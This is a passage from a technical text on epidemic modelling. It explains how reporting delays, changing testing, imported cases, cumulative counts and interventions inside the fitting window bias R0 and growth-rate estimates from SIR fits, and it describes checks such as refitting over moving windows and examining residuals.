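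The method assumes that reporting delays stay the same, but they may change when an outbreak strains the health system. In *Quantifying, Understanding, and Correcting for Delays in Routine Dengue Case Reporting*, Susong, Lim and colleagues (2026) saved successive versions of the dengue counts for 46 countries and territories in the Americas. More severe outbreaks tended to have slower reporting, so a correction based on delays from a quieter period would be too small.

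The alternative is to drop the incomplete days, which reduces precision but causes no bias during exponential growth. In *A decoupled ensemble framework for real-time nowcasting of COVID-19 case numbers*, Xiong, Peng and colleagues (2026) object that the usual cut of 7 to 14 days discards the period that matters most for current decisions. They instead forecast the next 14 days of cases and estimated Rt from the extended series, which reduced the error in Rt by 38% during Hong Kong's Omicron outbreaks. But they trained their models on four months of earlier data, which nobody has in the first weeks of a new outbreak. Dropping days is also impractical when reporting is very slow, as in the dengue data, where counts took an average of 13.9 weeks to reach their final value.

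Nowcasting recovers only cases that will eventually reach the database. *Nowcasting officially reported highly pathogenic avian influenza outbreak counts* includes a simulation in which a quarter of outbreaks never enter the records, and no method can recover those outbreaks from the records alone.

### Changing ascertainment

Under-reporting does not bias the estimated growth rate if the share of infections detected stays constant, because it lowers every count by the same factor. If that share changes over time, the growth rate of the counts is the true growth rate r plus the growth rate of the share.

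In the example city, suppose the detected share doubles over 14 days because more people can get a test. This adds (ln 2)/14, or about 0.05 per day, to the apparent growth rate. The analyst measures 0.19 instead of 0.14 and estimates R0 at about 3.7 instead of 3. If laboratories reach capacity and the detected share halves over 14 days, the apparent growth rate is 0.09 and the estimated R0 is 2.3.

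Much larger changes are possible early in an outbreak. Tsang and colleagues note that US laboratories went from testing fewer than 300 people a day in late February 2020 to more than 10,000 a day in early March.

China's National Health Commission issued seven versions of its COVID-19 case definition between 15 January and 3 March 2020. The first required a confirmed case to have a link to Wuhan, four clinical signs of viral pneumonia (including failed antibiotic treatment) and a full genome sequence of the virus. The second version, on 18 January, dropped the antibiotic condition and accepted a PCR test, which detects the virus's genetic material. The fifth, on 4 February, let doctors in Hubei, the province around Wuhan, confirm cases from symptoms and chest scans alone. According to *Survival-Convolution Models for Predicting COVID-19 Cases and Assessing Effects of Mitigation Strategies*,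 China reported 19,198 cases over 12 and 13 February, after the change in diagnostic criteria.

Tsang and colleagues fitted exponential growth to cases by date of first symptoms, allowing the share of infections detected to jump with each substantive change in the case definition. They estimated that this share rose 7.1-fold from the first version to the second, 2.8-fold from the second to the fourth and 4.2-fold from the fourth to the fifth. Before the lockdown of 23 January, the estimated growth rate in Wuhan was 0.15 per day without the adjustment and 0.08 with it. Across Wuhan, the rest of Hubei and the rest of China, the adjustment lowered the R0 estimates from 2.8–3.5 to 1.8–2.0.

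The direction of this bias is clear, but its size is less certain. Faster growth and a larger jump in detection both make the case curve steeper, and the model could separate them only by assuming steady growth before the lockdown. *Transmission dynamics and control measures of COVID-19 outbreak in China* gives some support for a large jump, estimating that the detected share rose from 3.5% before 19 January to 36.6% afterwards. But Overton and colleagues used travel out of Wuhan to estimate the true number of cases there, and found growth of 0.25 per day. With Tsang's assumptions about the time between cases, that would mean an R0 of about 4.9.

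Published summaries can omit the correction. *Early reports of epidemiological parameters of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Allen, Parry and Glass, 2021) collects 90 estimates of the reproduction number, ranging from 0.3 to 14.8. Its table lists Tsang's result as 2.8–3.5, the range without the correction.

The simplest protection is to fit only dates that share one case definition and one testing policy. If that leaves too few days, the model can include a jump in ascertainment at the known date of the change. If the series uses symptom dates, the jump should begin some days earlier, because doctors apply the new definition to people who are already ill.

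### Imported cases and the start date

In the SIR model, every new infection comes from someone already in the city. If m infected travellers also arrive each day, the number of infectious people, I, grows at a rate of r + m/I instead of r. Around day 33, the example city has 100 infectious people, and five arrivals a day would raise the apparent growth rate from 0.14 to 0.19. By day 60, with 4,450 infectious people, the same arrivals would make almost no difference.

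Deleting imported cases from the data does not fully solve this, because some of them infect local people. The fit would attribute those infections to earlier local cases and overestimate R0. Adding the imported cases to the infectious group in the model and fitting only the locally acquired cases is better. Xiong and colleagues excluded imported cases, but these made up less than 5% of the total in the waves they studied.

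The first reports are also a poor guide to when an outbreak started. The World Health Organization learned of Ebola in Liberia on 31 March 2014, but few cases followed until June. *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens* (King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues, 2015) therefore starts its Liberian series in the week ending 1 June. Including April and May would have lowered the estimated growth rate.

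Brizzi, O'Driscoll and Dorigatti (2022), in *Refining Reproduction Number Estimates to Account for Unobserved Generations of Infection*, start at the first seven consecutive days with no zero counts. For the end of the exponential phase, they cite a rule of thumb that total infections should not exceed the square root of the population. The example city reaches that limit, about 3,200 infections, on day 55. The rule is cautious, since growth is still 0.138 per day on day 80.

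Wherever the window starts, the analyst should estimate the number of people infectious on that day instead of using the first reported count. If ten people are infectious but the model starts with one, the fitted curve must grow ten times as much to reach the same later counts. Over 30 days, this adds (ln 10)/30, or 0.077 per day, to the growth rate and raises R0 to 4.1.

Methods that estimate Rt directly from case counts have a similar weakness. EpiEstim, a widely used program, divides each day's new cases by the earlier cases that could have caused them, each weighted by how infectious it is likely to be that day. If surveillance missed the first generations of infection, the divisor is too small and the estimate of Rt is too high. Brizzi and colleagues fit a line to the logarithms of the first counts, extend it backwards to fill in the missing cases, then run EpiEstim. In simulations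 where the first two generations of cases were missing from the data, this removed most of the bias.

The corrected method gave an R0 of 3.6 in the United Kingdom, 3.9 in Sweden, 5.2 in Italy and 8.7 in the United States for the first week of sustained COVID-19 transmission. All four were lower than the uncorrected estimates. The US figure is still suspiciously high, and filling in missing early cases does not correct for the rapid expansion of testing there.

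Methods other than EpiEstim also overestimate the reproduction number early in an outbreak. O'Driscoll, Harry and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparative Analysis of Statistical Methods to Estimate the Reproduction Number*, tested seven common methods on simulated epidemics with a known R0 and an average of 20 days between one infection and the next. With six weeks of noise-free data, most estimates were too high, and the methods' average errors ranged from 0.68 to 1.29. With 15 weeks, they ranged from 0.32 to 0.48. The 95% intervals narrowed faster than the bias shrank, so they contained the true value less often at 15 weeks than at six. Missing early infections explained part of the bias, but some remained even with complete reporting, and O'Driscoll and colleagues leave its cause open.

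As the bias shrinks, the estimate of R0 falls, which can look like the effect of an intervention. O'Driscoll and colleagues cite an early analysis from China, in which the reproduction number fell from 7.93 on 29 December 2019 to 2.60 on 18 January 2020. The analysts credited control measures, but the largest drop came before 2 January, when no significant measures were in place.

Britton and Scalia Tomba (2019), in *Estimation in emerging epidemics*, describe errors that push R0 the other way. These arise when researchers estimate the generation interval from contact tracing. In an Ebola-like example with a true R0 of 1.7 and a correctly estimated growth rate:

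- The over-representation of short intervals during growth reduces the average from 15 days to 12.6 and R0 to 1.57.
- Using the time between the two people's first symptoms instead of the time between their infections leaves the average unchanged but usually makes the intervals more variable. Doubling their relative spread lowers R0 by about 10%.
- Keeping only patients with a single possible infector also favours short intervals, and lowers R0 by 12%.

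Together they could lower the estimate of R0 by as much as 23%. An analyst can't count on this reduction to cancel the early overestimation, because the size of each depends on the outbreak and the method.

### Cumulative counts

Analysts sometimes fit the running total of cases because it makes a smoother curve, but the smoothness is misleading because each total includes the errors from earlier days. If a laboratory misses 20 cases on Monday, the total is 20 too low on Monday and on every later day until someone corrects it. Least squares and the usual likelihoods assume that each point has its own independent error. If daily errors are independent and equal in size, the errors in the running totals on days 13 and 14 have a correlation of 0.96, so the second point adds little new information, but the fit still counts it as a full observation.

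King and colleagues simulated 500 outbreaks at each of three noise levels and fitted the same model to the weekly and the cumulative counts. Both fits gave about the right R0 on average. But with cumulative counts, the nominal 99% confidence intervals contained the true R0 only about 25% of the time, and the fits greatly underestimated the noise in the data.

Published Ebola estimates show the same pattern. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* compares 16 country-level estimates of R0. The typical confidence interval was about 85% narrower for the 11 based on cumulative counts than for the five based on weekly or similar counts.

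If an agency publishes only running totals, the analyst should subtract each total from the next before fitting. A negative result means the agency has removed cases from its records, and a sudden spike may be a backlog. Both are easy to overlook in a cumulative curve.

### Cases, hospital admissions or deaths

Hospital admissions and deaths depend less on who can get a test, so the share of infections they capture is often more stable, but they arrive later and in smaller numbers. The table shows each series for the example city, using illustrative values for the share of infections counted and the delay.

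| Series | Share of infections counted | Delay from infection | Count on day 60 | Count on day 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported cases | 25% | 10 days | 58 | 940 |
| Hospital admissions | 3% | 12 days | 5 | 86 |
| Deaths | 0.5% | 20 days | 0.3 | 5 |

With Poisson noise, the standard error of a growth rate r estimated from n events is roughly r/√n. By day 60 there have been about two deaths, too few to estimate growth. By day 80 there have been about 33, and the standard error is 0.024. If testing has doubled the detected share of infections over the previous two weeks, a fit to reported cases would overestimate the growth rate by 0.05, so deaths would probably give the better estimate. But daily infections will have risen 16-fold during the 20-day wait for more deaths. Admissions are a reasonable compromise, with a standard error of about 0.02 by day 60 and less than 0.01 by day 80.

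O'Driscoll and colleagues recommend using admissions or deaths while testing capacity is growing, provided that these are reported steadily. But *Practical considerations* warns that admissions depend on free beds, that the reported share of COVID-19 deaths changed over time, and that both series depend on which age groups are being infected. If an outbreak moves from students to their grandparents, deaths will grow faster than infections. The paper suggests monitoring a fixed group instead, such as clinic patients whose symptoms began recently, which would give a short delay and steadier ascertainment.

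When several series are available, it helps to fit each one separately and compare their growth rates over the same infection dates. The rates should agree if ascertainment and delays are constant. If cases are growing at 0.19 per day and admissions at 0.14, expanding testing is a likely explanation, and the analyst should check the testing records before converting either rate into R0.

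## How an intervention biases the fitted parameters

An SIR fit with a constant transmission rate β produces one value for the whole fitting window. If an intervention or a voluntary change in behaviour lowers β, the meaning of that value depends on where the window lies:

- If the window ends before transmission changes, the estimate can be right for its period and still lead to a badly wrong forecast.
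- If the window spans the change, the estimate is a mixture that describes neither period.
- If the window covers the whole wave, the model attributes the decline to immunity, because nothing else in its equations can end an epidemic.

Suppose the example city closes its schools and workplaces on day 60, and β immediately falls by 60%, from 0.21 to 0.084 per day. The growth rate drops from 0.14 to 0.014 per day, and the reproduction number from 3 to 1.2. Unless stated otherwise, the analyst knows that γ is 0.07 per day, so the errors below don't come from the trade-off between β and γ.

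### A window that ends before the change

A fit to days 30–60 gives a growth rate of 0.14 and an R0 of 3. Extended to day 80, the fitted curve predicts 72,000 infectious people, 12 times the actual number of about 5,900. Every parameter was correct on the day of the fit, so more precise early data would only have narrowed the interval around the wrong forecast.

Data from before the change can't show how people will respond later. *Systematic biases in disease forecasting* (Eksin, Paarporn and Weitz) compares an ordinary SIR model with one in which people reduce their contacts as current or cumulative cases rise. The two epidemics started at nearly the same speed, but the one with behaviour change ended with far fewer cases.

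The West African Ebola epidemic shows the same problem in real data. *Changing Burial Practices Explain Temporal Trends in the 2014 Ebola Outbreak* (2017) fits models with and without behaviour change to data cut off at successive dates, then compares their forecasts with the whole outbreak. Early on, the two models performed about equally well. Their forecasts varied widely depending on the last data point included, and neither was good until the data reached October or November 2014, when incidence stopped growing exponentially. The model with behaviour change improved considerably only after that, once the data contained some sign of the change, and its error in the final size was then often ten times smaller.

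### A window that spans the change

Take a window of T days in which a fraction f of the time falls before the change, and fit a straight line to y(t), the logarithm of prevalence. The least-squares slope is

slope = (12/T³) ∫ (t − T/2) y(t) dt, from t = 0 to T

Integrating by parts turns this into a weighted average of the growth rate y′ at each moment. With u = t/T as the position in the window,

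slope = ∫ 6u(1 − u) y′ du, from u = 0 to 1

The weight 6u(1 − u) is largest in the middle of the window and falls to zero at both ends. If the growth rate is r1 before the change and r2 after it, the integral gives

slope = r1·F + r2·(1 − F), where F = 3f² − 2f³

Suppose the window is 28 days long and the change comes after 21 days, so f = 0.75. Then F is 0.84, the fitted growth rate is 0.120 per day, and the estimate of R0 is 2.7. If the change comes halfway through the window, F is 0.5, the fitted growth rate is 0.077 per day, and the estimate of R0 is 2.1.

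An estimate of 2.1 is misleading for both periods. If 2.1 were R0, cutting transmission by 52% would stop growth, but the same cut from the true starting value of 3 would leave a reproduction number of about 1.4. If 2.1 described current spread, infections would be doubling every nine days, but they are doubling every 50.

The bias is hard to detect from how well the line fits. With f = 0.75 and no noise, the straight line still accounts for 97% of the variation in log prevalence. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval treats the bend in the curve as random scatter and gives an interval for R0 of 2.6 to 2.8, which excludes both 3 and 1.2.

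Case reports are closer to incidence than to prevalence, and incidence reacts differently. When β falls by 60%, the number of infectious people stays the same for the moment, but new infections fall at once to 0.4 times their previous level. They then grow slowly from there. This step adds a negative term to the fitted slope:

6f(1 − f) × ln(0.4)/T

For f = 0.75 and a 28-day window, the term is −0.037 per day. This lowers the fitted growth rate to 0.083 per day and the estimate of R0 from 2.7 to 2.2. The table shows the results when the change occurs at other points in the same window.

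| Share of window before the change | R0 from log prevalence | R0 from log incidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 75% | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 25% | 1.5 | 0.96 |
| 0% | 1.2 | 1.2 |

When a quarter of the fitting window falls before the closure, the incidence fit indicates a shrinking epidemic, even though infections grow in both periods. An estimate that mixes the two periods may therefore not lie between the true values before and after the closure.

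In practice, people take several days to change their habits, and variable reporting delays spread the step out further. Spreading the step over a few days makes it harder to see on a graph but hardly alters the fitted slope, because the weights change little from one day to the next.

The step in β also makes it riskier to fit the model's prevalence curve to incidence data, because the ratio of incidence to prevalence changes with β. *Mapping Incidence and Prevalence Peak Data for SIR Modeling Applications* shows that using incidence in place of prevalence biased the SIR parameters in an earlier forecasting application, even though the model included no intervention.

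Behaviour can also change gradually, rather than on a specific date. *Characterizing the reproduction number of epidemics with early sub-exponential growth dynamics* (2016) models this with a transmission rate that declines exponentially from β0 towards a lower level φβ0 at a rate q. Infections then grow more slowly than exponentially from the outset, as they did in some parts of West Africa during the 2014–15 Ebola epidemic even before control measures began.

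Suppose β in the example city drifts in this way towards the level where the reproduction number is 1, with q = 0.02 per day. Over 28 days the reproduction number falls from 3 to 2.1, and a straight line fitted to log prevalence gives an R0 of 2.5. Prevalence stays within 14% of the line throughout the window, so ordinary noise in the counts could easily hide the curvature.

Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, estimated growth rates for Italy that could vary over time. Confirmed cases there doubled in just over three days in late February 2020, but the doubling time was already four days by the beginning of March. Authorities had locked down some northern towns on 22–23 February. An analyst who started the fitting window in March, before any national measure, would have missed the fastest growth.

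### When delays misplace the change

So far, cases have been dated by infection. With a ten-day reporting delay, the closure on day 60 first affects the reports on day 70. In the ten days after the closure, daily reports rise from 58 to about 230. The fitted growth rate for those days is 0.14 and the reproduction number is 3, the same as before the closure. Someone looking for an effect in these reports would conclude that the closure had failed, even though daily infections had already dropped by 60%.

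The reports from days 60 to 70 are still useful for estimating R0, because everyone reported by day 70 caught the disease before the intervention. Fitting only the reports up to day 60 would discard the ten days with the largest and least noisy counts.

A window that starts just after the closure has the opposite problem. In reports from days 61–74, the first ten days reflect infections from before the closure. A straight line through the log counts therefore gives a reproduction number of 1.5 instead of 1.2, which makes the closure look weaker than it was. Extending the fit to days 61–88 gives 1.1, because the step down in incidence outweighs the days of fast growth, and the closure looks stronger than it was.

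The remedy is to convert the window into infection dates before deciding which days belong to which period. Because real delays vary, some days' reports include infections from both periods. If most delays are between 5 and 15 days, this affects reports from about day 65 to day 75, and it is best to leave them out of both fits.

A ten-day delay is realistic. From 13 March 2020, British authorities told people with symptoms to stay at home and tested only those who later needed hospital care. Pellis and colleagues put the mean incubation period at 4.85 days and the mean time from symptoms to hospital in the UK at 5.14 days, about ten days in total. Confirmed cases kept growing at 0.24 per day for nine days after the self-isolation advice, rising about eightfold. Italian cases followed a similar pattern after the government closed schools nationwide on 5 March. But Italy ordered a national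 lockdown only four days after closing its schools, so the lag in these curves isn't a clean measure of delay, and the timing of a bend doesn't show which measure caused it.

Some lag remains even without case reports. *Trends in SARS-CoV-2 infection prevalence during England's roadmap out of lockdown* uses survey data on the share of people infected, which don't depend on who seeks a test. It finds a delay of 8 days (95% interval 7 to 10) between a change in restrictions and the corresponding change in the reproduction number.

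### A window that covers the whole wave

Analysts who study an outbreak afterwards often fit the rise, peak and decline together. If transmission had stayed constant, they could estimate β and γ separately from a complete wave. But if people ended the wave by changing their behaviour, the model can reproduce the decline only through susceptible depletion.

A 60% cut in β would not end growth in the example city, so suppose instead that β falls by 75% on day 60. The reproduction number becomes 0.75, and infections decline by about 1.75% a day. By the end, about 20,000 people, or 0.2% of the city, have caught the disease.

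Suppose we fit an SIR model with constant β to this wave, fixing γ at 0.07 and leaving ascertainment free. Matching the growth of 0.14 per day requires an R0 of 3, but an SIR epidemic with that R0 eventually declines at 0.058 per day, more than three times as fast as the data. Matching the slower decline in the data requires an R0 of 1.3. The best fit usually lies between these values, depending on how many days and how much weight fall on each side of the peak, so the estimate of R0 is too low.

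The final size is still far too high. Even an R0 of 1.3 implies that 42% of the city catches the disease, 200 times the true figure. Fitting a model with 4.2 million infections to a small number of reports forces the ascertainment estimate down. If the city really detects one infection in four, it reports about 5,000 cases, and the fitted ascertainment is roughly 0.1%. An analyst can check that value against an antibody survey or the number of deaths.

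Whether the fit overestimates or underestimates R0 depends on the value at which γ is fixed. If the analyst also fits γ, the model can match both slopes with γ = 0.0175 and R0 = 9. These values imply an infectious period of 57 days and an epidemic that infects nearly everyone in the city.

Kermack and McKendrick's fit of their model to the 1906 plague epidemic in Bombay seems to have suffered from a similar problem. The figure showing this fit is the most reproduced in books on mathematical epidemiology, according to Bacaër's *The model of Kermack and McKendrick for the plague epidemic in Bombay*, which shows that assuming constant parameters leads to quite unrealistic values for them. Plague returned to Bombay every year in a regular seasonal pattern from 1897 until at least 1911, so transmission was changing for reasons that the model left out.

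If the analyst fixes ascertainment at a realistic level, immunity can no longer account for the decline. A constant-β model may then fit something like an average of the growth and the decline. This poor fit is easier to notice than a good fit with an unrealistic ascertainment. *Multivariable Behavioral Change Modeling of Epidemics in the Presence of Undetected Infections* reports simulations in which epidemics rose briefly and then declined for longer. Models without behaviour change estimated a reproduction number of about 1 throughout, and epidemics generated from those fitted models infected fewer than ten people on average.

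### Constant and behavioural models fitted to US deaths

The most direct test on real data comes from Pant, Lalovic and colleagues (2026), in *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior*. They fitted four models to daily COVID-19 deaths in 19 US states and Washington, DC, from 1 March to 1 July 2020. All four are SEIR models with an extra group for people who have died. The baseline model keeps the transmission rate at β0. In the other three, transmission falls as the daily number of deaths, δI, rises:

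- exponential: β(t) = β0 e^(−ζδI)
- rational: β(t) = β0/(1 + ζδI)
- mixed: β(t) = β0 e^(−ζδI)/(1 + ζδI)

Here δ is the rate at which infectious people die, and ζ measures how strongly the population responds to deaths. With ζ = 0, each behavioural model reduces to the baseline. The fits used a fixed latent period of 3 days and a fixed infectious period of 10 days, and estimated R0, the initial prevalence, δ and, for the behavioural models, ζ. They used approximate Bayesian computation, which simulates the model with many parameter sets and keeps those whose output is close to the data.

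The mixed model had a lower median error than the baseline in 18 of the 20 locations. In Ohio, for example, the normalised squared error fell from 0.069 to 0.006. Deaths in many places rose steeply and declined slowly, but the baseline curves dropped too fast after the peak. The Bayes factor, which measures the strength of the evidence for one model over another, favoured the mixed model in the same 18 locations and exceeded 20 in 12 of them. Some improvement in fit was to be expected, because the behavioural models have one more parameter than the baseline.

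In all 20 locations, the baseline gave a lower median R0 and a larger final size than the mixed model. The difference in R0 had a median of 1.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 2.67. The difference in final size had a median of 2.96 percentage points and was as high as 7.87 points in Wisconsin. The exponential and rational models showed the same pattern.

To rule out poor data as the cause, Pant and colleagues used the behavioural models to simulate deaths, with parameters based on Massachusetts and a little random noise added. Fitting the model that had generated the data recovered the true R0 and final size. Fitting the baseline model underestimated R0 and overestimated the final size, and both errors grew as the simulated behavioural response became stronger.

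The two errors occur together for the same reason as in the example city. With the infectious period fixed, a constant-β model must fit both the fast rise and the slow decline with one R0, and the slow decline pulls the estimate down. In a behavioural model, β can start high enough to reproduce the rise and then fall as deaths accumulate. The behavioural model also predicts fewer total infections for a given R0, because lower transmission around the peak reduces the number of infections that occur after the population reaches the immunity threshold.

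That last point is the subject of the paper's theorem. Among models with the same R0, it proves that one in which β(t) never exceeds β0 has a final size no larger than that of the constant model. The proof divides the equation for S by S and integrates it over the epidemic. If z is the share of the population eventually infected, this gives

−ln(1 − z) ≤ R0 z

At the constant model's final size, the two sides of this inequality are equal. For any larger z, the left side is greater than the right, so no behavioural model can have a larger final size.

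The theorem compares models with equal R0, so it doesn't establish that the dual bias is mathematically inevitable, although Pant and colleagues say it does. The fitted baseline had a lower R0 than the behavioural models, which by itself reduces the final size. The evidence that the baseline still overestimates the final size when both models are fitted to the same deaths comes from the 20 locations and the simulations.

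The gap of about three percentage points is also specific to these behavioural models. In all three, transmission returns to β0 as deaths fall to zero, so the epidemic can end only after more than 1 − 1/R0 of the population has been infected. With an R0 of 3, that threshold is two thirds, whatever the value of ζ. If people stay cautious after deaths decline, or a government keeps its restrictions in place, the true final size can be far smaller and the constant model's error far larger, as with the 0.2% and 42% in the example.

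The data favoured the constant model weakly in Iowa, with a Bayes factor of about 2 to 1, and much more strongly in New York, at 50 to 1. The New York result is unexpected because the state had strict measures and well-documented changes in behaviour. Its deaths rose and fell almost symmetrically, without the long tail that the behavioural models produce. Pant and colleagues acknowledge that a fast decline could reflect either a weak response or one that suppressed transmission almost at once, and that their models can't distinguish the two.

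The prior on ζ may also have put the behavioural models at a disadvantage in New York. It had the same range everywhere, from 0 to 0.05, even though ζ multiplies the absolute number of deaths rather than deaths per person. In the exponential model, ζ = 0.002 cuts transmission by 63% at 500 deaths a day. Only 4% of the prior lies below that value, and most of the rest implies that transmission nearly stopped at that death rate.

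The choice of locations limits how far the results apply. The study excluded 31 of the 51 locations, mainly because they had too few deaths or because the first wave had not clearly declined by July. These criteria were likely to exclude places where behaviour turned the peak into a long plateau. The study also didn't test how the gaps change with other latent or infectious periods, and the size of the gap in R0 probably depends on both.

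### Changing transmission mistaken for memory

Researchers can also respond to a poor SIR fit by making the model more flexible in some other way. Fractional-order models replace the ordinary derivative in the SIR equations with one that depends on the whole history of the epidemic. An extra parameter, the order α, controls how strong this dependence is. An order of 1 gives the usual SIR model, and researchers commonly interpret a fitted order below 1 as a sign that the epidemic has "memory", for example because past exposure affects present behaviour.

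Hossain and Alam (2026), in *Fractional Order or False Memory*, tested this interpretation by fitting a fractional model with constant β to incidence simulated from an ordinary SIR model. They simulated 160 days in a population of one million, with an R0 of 2.5 and a smooth reduction in transmission around day 40.

| Reduction in transmission | Best-fitting order, daily time steps |
|---|---|
| None | 0.95 |
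| 25% | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.80 |
| 75% | 1.00 |

The best-fitting order of 0.95 without any reduction in transmission is a numerical artefact. The model advanced in steps of one day, and the lower order compensated for the resulting error. With steps of a quarter of a day, the best-fitting order returned to 1. For the 50% reduction, it stayed at 0.80 or below even with the finer steps, because the fit reproduced the slower growth after the intervention as a memory effect. The 25% reduction also gave an order of 0.95, but Hossain and Alam didn't repeat that fit with finer steps, so it is unclear how much of the drop below 1 came from the change in transmission.

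The order doesn't measure the strength of an intervention either. A 75% reduction in transmission pushed the reproduction number below 1 and made infections start falling early. No constant-β model reproduced this early decline at any order, and the best of the poor fits happened to have an order of 1.

Other departures from the SIR model did not have this effect. The fitted order was 1 for data simulated with a three-day latent period, and also for data simulated with less variable infectious periods than the SIR model assumes. With a reporting delay averaging six days, the fitted order was 0.95 using daily time steps and 1 using shorter steps.

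Early data from real epidemics are even weaker evidence of memory. For the first 60 days of reported cases in Bangladesh, an order of 0.6, the lowest tried, fit best, but the estimated growth rate was between 0.051 and 0.053 per day for every order from 0.6 to 1. Hossain and Alam attribute the better fit at low orders to a numerical limit on γ and to the assumption that transmission stayed constant while interventions were changing. In their simulations, models with different orders gave statistically indistinguishable fits to the same first 60 days, but the highest predicted peak was 75% above the lowest.

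An improved fit after adding a parameter is therefore weak evidence for the mechanism the parameter is supposed to represent. An analyst who estimates a fractional order below 1 should first fit an ordinary SIR model in which β can change, then check whether memory is still needed to explain the data.

### Checking the fitting window

The simplest check is to repeat the fit with different windows. Keep the start date fixed, move the end date forward one day at a time, and plot each estimate of R0 against the end date. If growth is constant, the estimates settle down and their intervals narrow around a steady value. If transmission has changed, they start to drift. In the example city, with a window that starts on day 40 and the original 60% cut on day 60, the estimates are:

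| Last day of the window | R0 from log prevalence | R0 from log incidence |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 65 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| 70 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 80 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 90 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

These are infection dates. With a ten-day reporting delay, the decline in the estimates begins on day 70. Even 40 days after the closure, the estimates are still well above the current value of 1.2 because the window keeps all the old data. A moving 14-day window would contain only post-closure days by day 74. Collecting more data doesn't solve the problem by itself. Eksin and colleagues repeatedly updated an SIR model with new observations from an outbreak in which behaviour changed. Its predictions remained poor, while a model that included behaviour change corrected its early errors.

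Refitting the model with later start dates and the same end date helps separate a real change in growth from errors in the first few counts, which can also make the estimate fall as the series gets longer. If the decline disappears once the first week or two are left out, the early data are the more likely cause. If it remains, growth has probably slowed within the rest of the window.

*The R0 package* (Obadia, Haneef and Boëlle, 2012) provides software that tries every combination of start and end dates within a chosen range. For the 1918 influenza epidemic in Germany, fitting the window from the first case to the peak gave a reproduction number of 1.34 (95% confidence interval 1.33 to 1.36). Fitting days 7 to 22, the window that best matched exponential growth, gave 1.56 (1.50 to 1.62). The intervals don't overlap, and the window that fitted worse gave the narrower one. Many other windows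 gave estimates between 1.50 and 1.62, and this agreement is better evidence for 1.56 than the confidence interval itself.

The program picks the window with the highest R-squared, the share of the variation that the fitted curve explains. This criterion tends to favour steep stretches, because the same amount of scatter is a smaller share of the variation when counts rise quickly. It can therefore select a run of days in which growth was fast by chance. The confidence interval also does not account for the search over windows. Plotting the estimates from all windows is safer than reporting only the one from the selected window.

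Short windows avoid some of the bias but give less precise estimates. If daily counts scatter by about 20% around an exponential curve, a 28-day window in the example city determines R0 to within about 0.1, a 14-day window to within 0.4 and a 7-day window only to within 1. *Transmission Dynamics and Control of the 2025 Lumpy Skin Disease Epidemic*, a study of a cattle disease in Sardinia, estimated the doubling time from just four weeks of growth, during which weekly outbreaks rose from 4 to 14. The estimate was 1.9 weeks, with a 95% interval from 0.9 to 9.2 weeks. Such data may contain no window that is both unaffected by the intervention and long enough to give a precise estimate.

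Plotting the residuals, the differences between the data and the fitted curve, in date order on the logarithmic scale can show a change in transmission even when R-squared is high. Such a change leaves long runs of residuals with the same sign, whereas random errors switch sign often. In the 28-day window with the closure after day 21, log prevalence is below the fitted line for the first eight days, above it for the next 15 and below it for the last five. On the final day, prevalence is 39% below the fitted value. A histogram of these residuals would look unremarkable because it omits their order.

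Spouge and Duesbery (2021), in *A comprehensive estimation of country-level basic reproduction numbers R0 for COVID-19*, automated this check. Their program extends a straight line through the log counts day by day and ends the exponential phase when the counts start to fall consistently below the line. Starting from the first day with at least 30 new cases in the seven-day average, the program placed the end of this phase on day 11 in Spain and day 18 in Germany, with growth rates of 0.34 and 0.24 per day.

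The rule depends on the assumed noise, and if an analyst overestimates it, almost any window will pass. When Spouge and Duesbery gave smoothed counts the errors appropriate to unsmoothed ones, the program accepted stretches that were visibly curving downwards. They had to reduce the assumed errors to match the smoothing.

Across 160 countries, the program also produced exponential phases of up to 256 days (in Ukraine) and an R0 of 0.17 for Equatorial Guinea. Neither result can describe a new disease spreading through a population that hasn't yet changed its behaviour. The program selects periods of steady growth, which can also occur under restrictions. A flat plot and random-looking residuals therefore support a constant β within the window, but whether that β corresponds to R0 depends on whether people had already changed their behaviour.

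A drifting estimate may not be due to the intervention, since laboratories reaching capacity, incomplete recent counts and growing immunity can also bend the case curve downwards. Immunity is an unlikely explanation if only a small share of the population has been infected. The analyst can test for the other two by checking whether hospital admissions and cases bend at the same time when both are plotted by date of infection.

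## Reading delayed peaks and flattened curves

A constant-β SIR model can produce a peak only through susceptible depletion, but reported cases can also level off or decline because transmission has fallen or because the health system is detecting a smaller share of infections. The epidemic is past its worst if depletion caused the peak, but it can resume as soon as people return to their old habits if the cause was a fall in transmission.

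### The general peak condition

If β can change over time, the equation for infectious people becomes

dI/dt = (β(t)s − γ)I

where s is the susceptible share of the population. Prevalence stops rising when

β(t)s = γ

With constant β, prevalence peaks only at s = 1/R0, when two thirds of the example city have been infected. If transmission is cut by a proportion c, the condition becomes (1 − c)s = 1/R0, which many combinations of immunity and reduced transmission satisfy. Prevalence in the example city can peak with 44% infected and a 40% cut, 20% infected and a 58% cut, or almost nobody infected and a 67% cut. The peak alone doesn't show which of these occurred.

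The condition applies to prevalence. Incidence can peak earlier, as it does in the example city on day 60, when the 60% cut begins.

Falling ascertainment can also flatten reported cases, but only if the detected share of infections falls as fast as infections grow. If infections grow at 0.14 per day, that share would have to halve every five days, which can't continue for long. At 0.014 per day, it would only have to halve every 50 days, so a flat series is harder to interpret once growth has slowed.

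### A lasting cut in transmission

Suppose people in the example city cut transmission by 40% from the first day and never relax. The reproduction number starts at 1.8 instead of 3, growth slows to 0.056 per day, and infections double every 12 days instead of every five. The peak formula gives 1 − (1 + ln 1.8)/1.8, so 12% of the city is infectious at the peak, compared with 30% without the cut. The peak comes around day 280 instead of day 120, and the final size falls from 94% to 73%. If the same cut starts on day 60, the peak height and final size are almost the same as with the day-one cut, but the peak comes around day 190.

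This lower, later and wider curve is the flattened curve of public health campaigns. A stronger measure produces an early, low peak instead. A 75% cut in transmission on day 60 brings the reproduction number below 1, so prevalence peaks that same day at 4,450 people. A delayed peak is therefore a sign of a moderate reduction in transmission.

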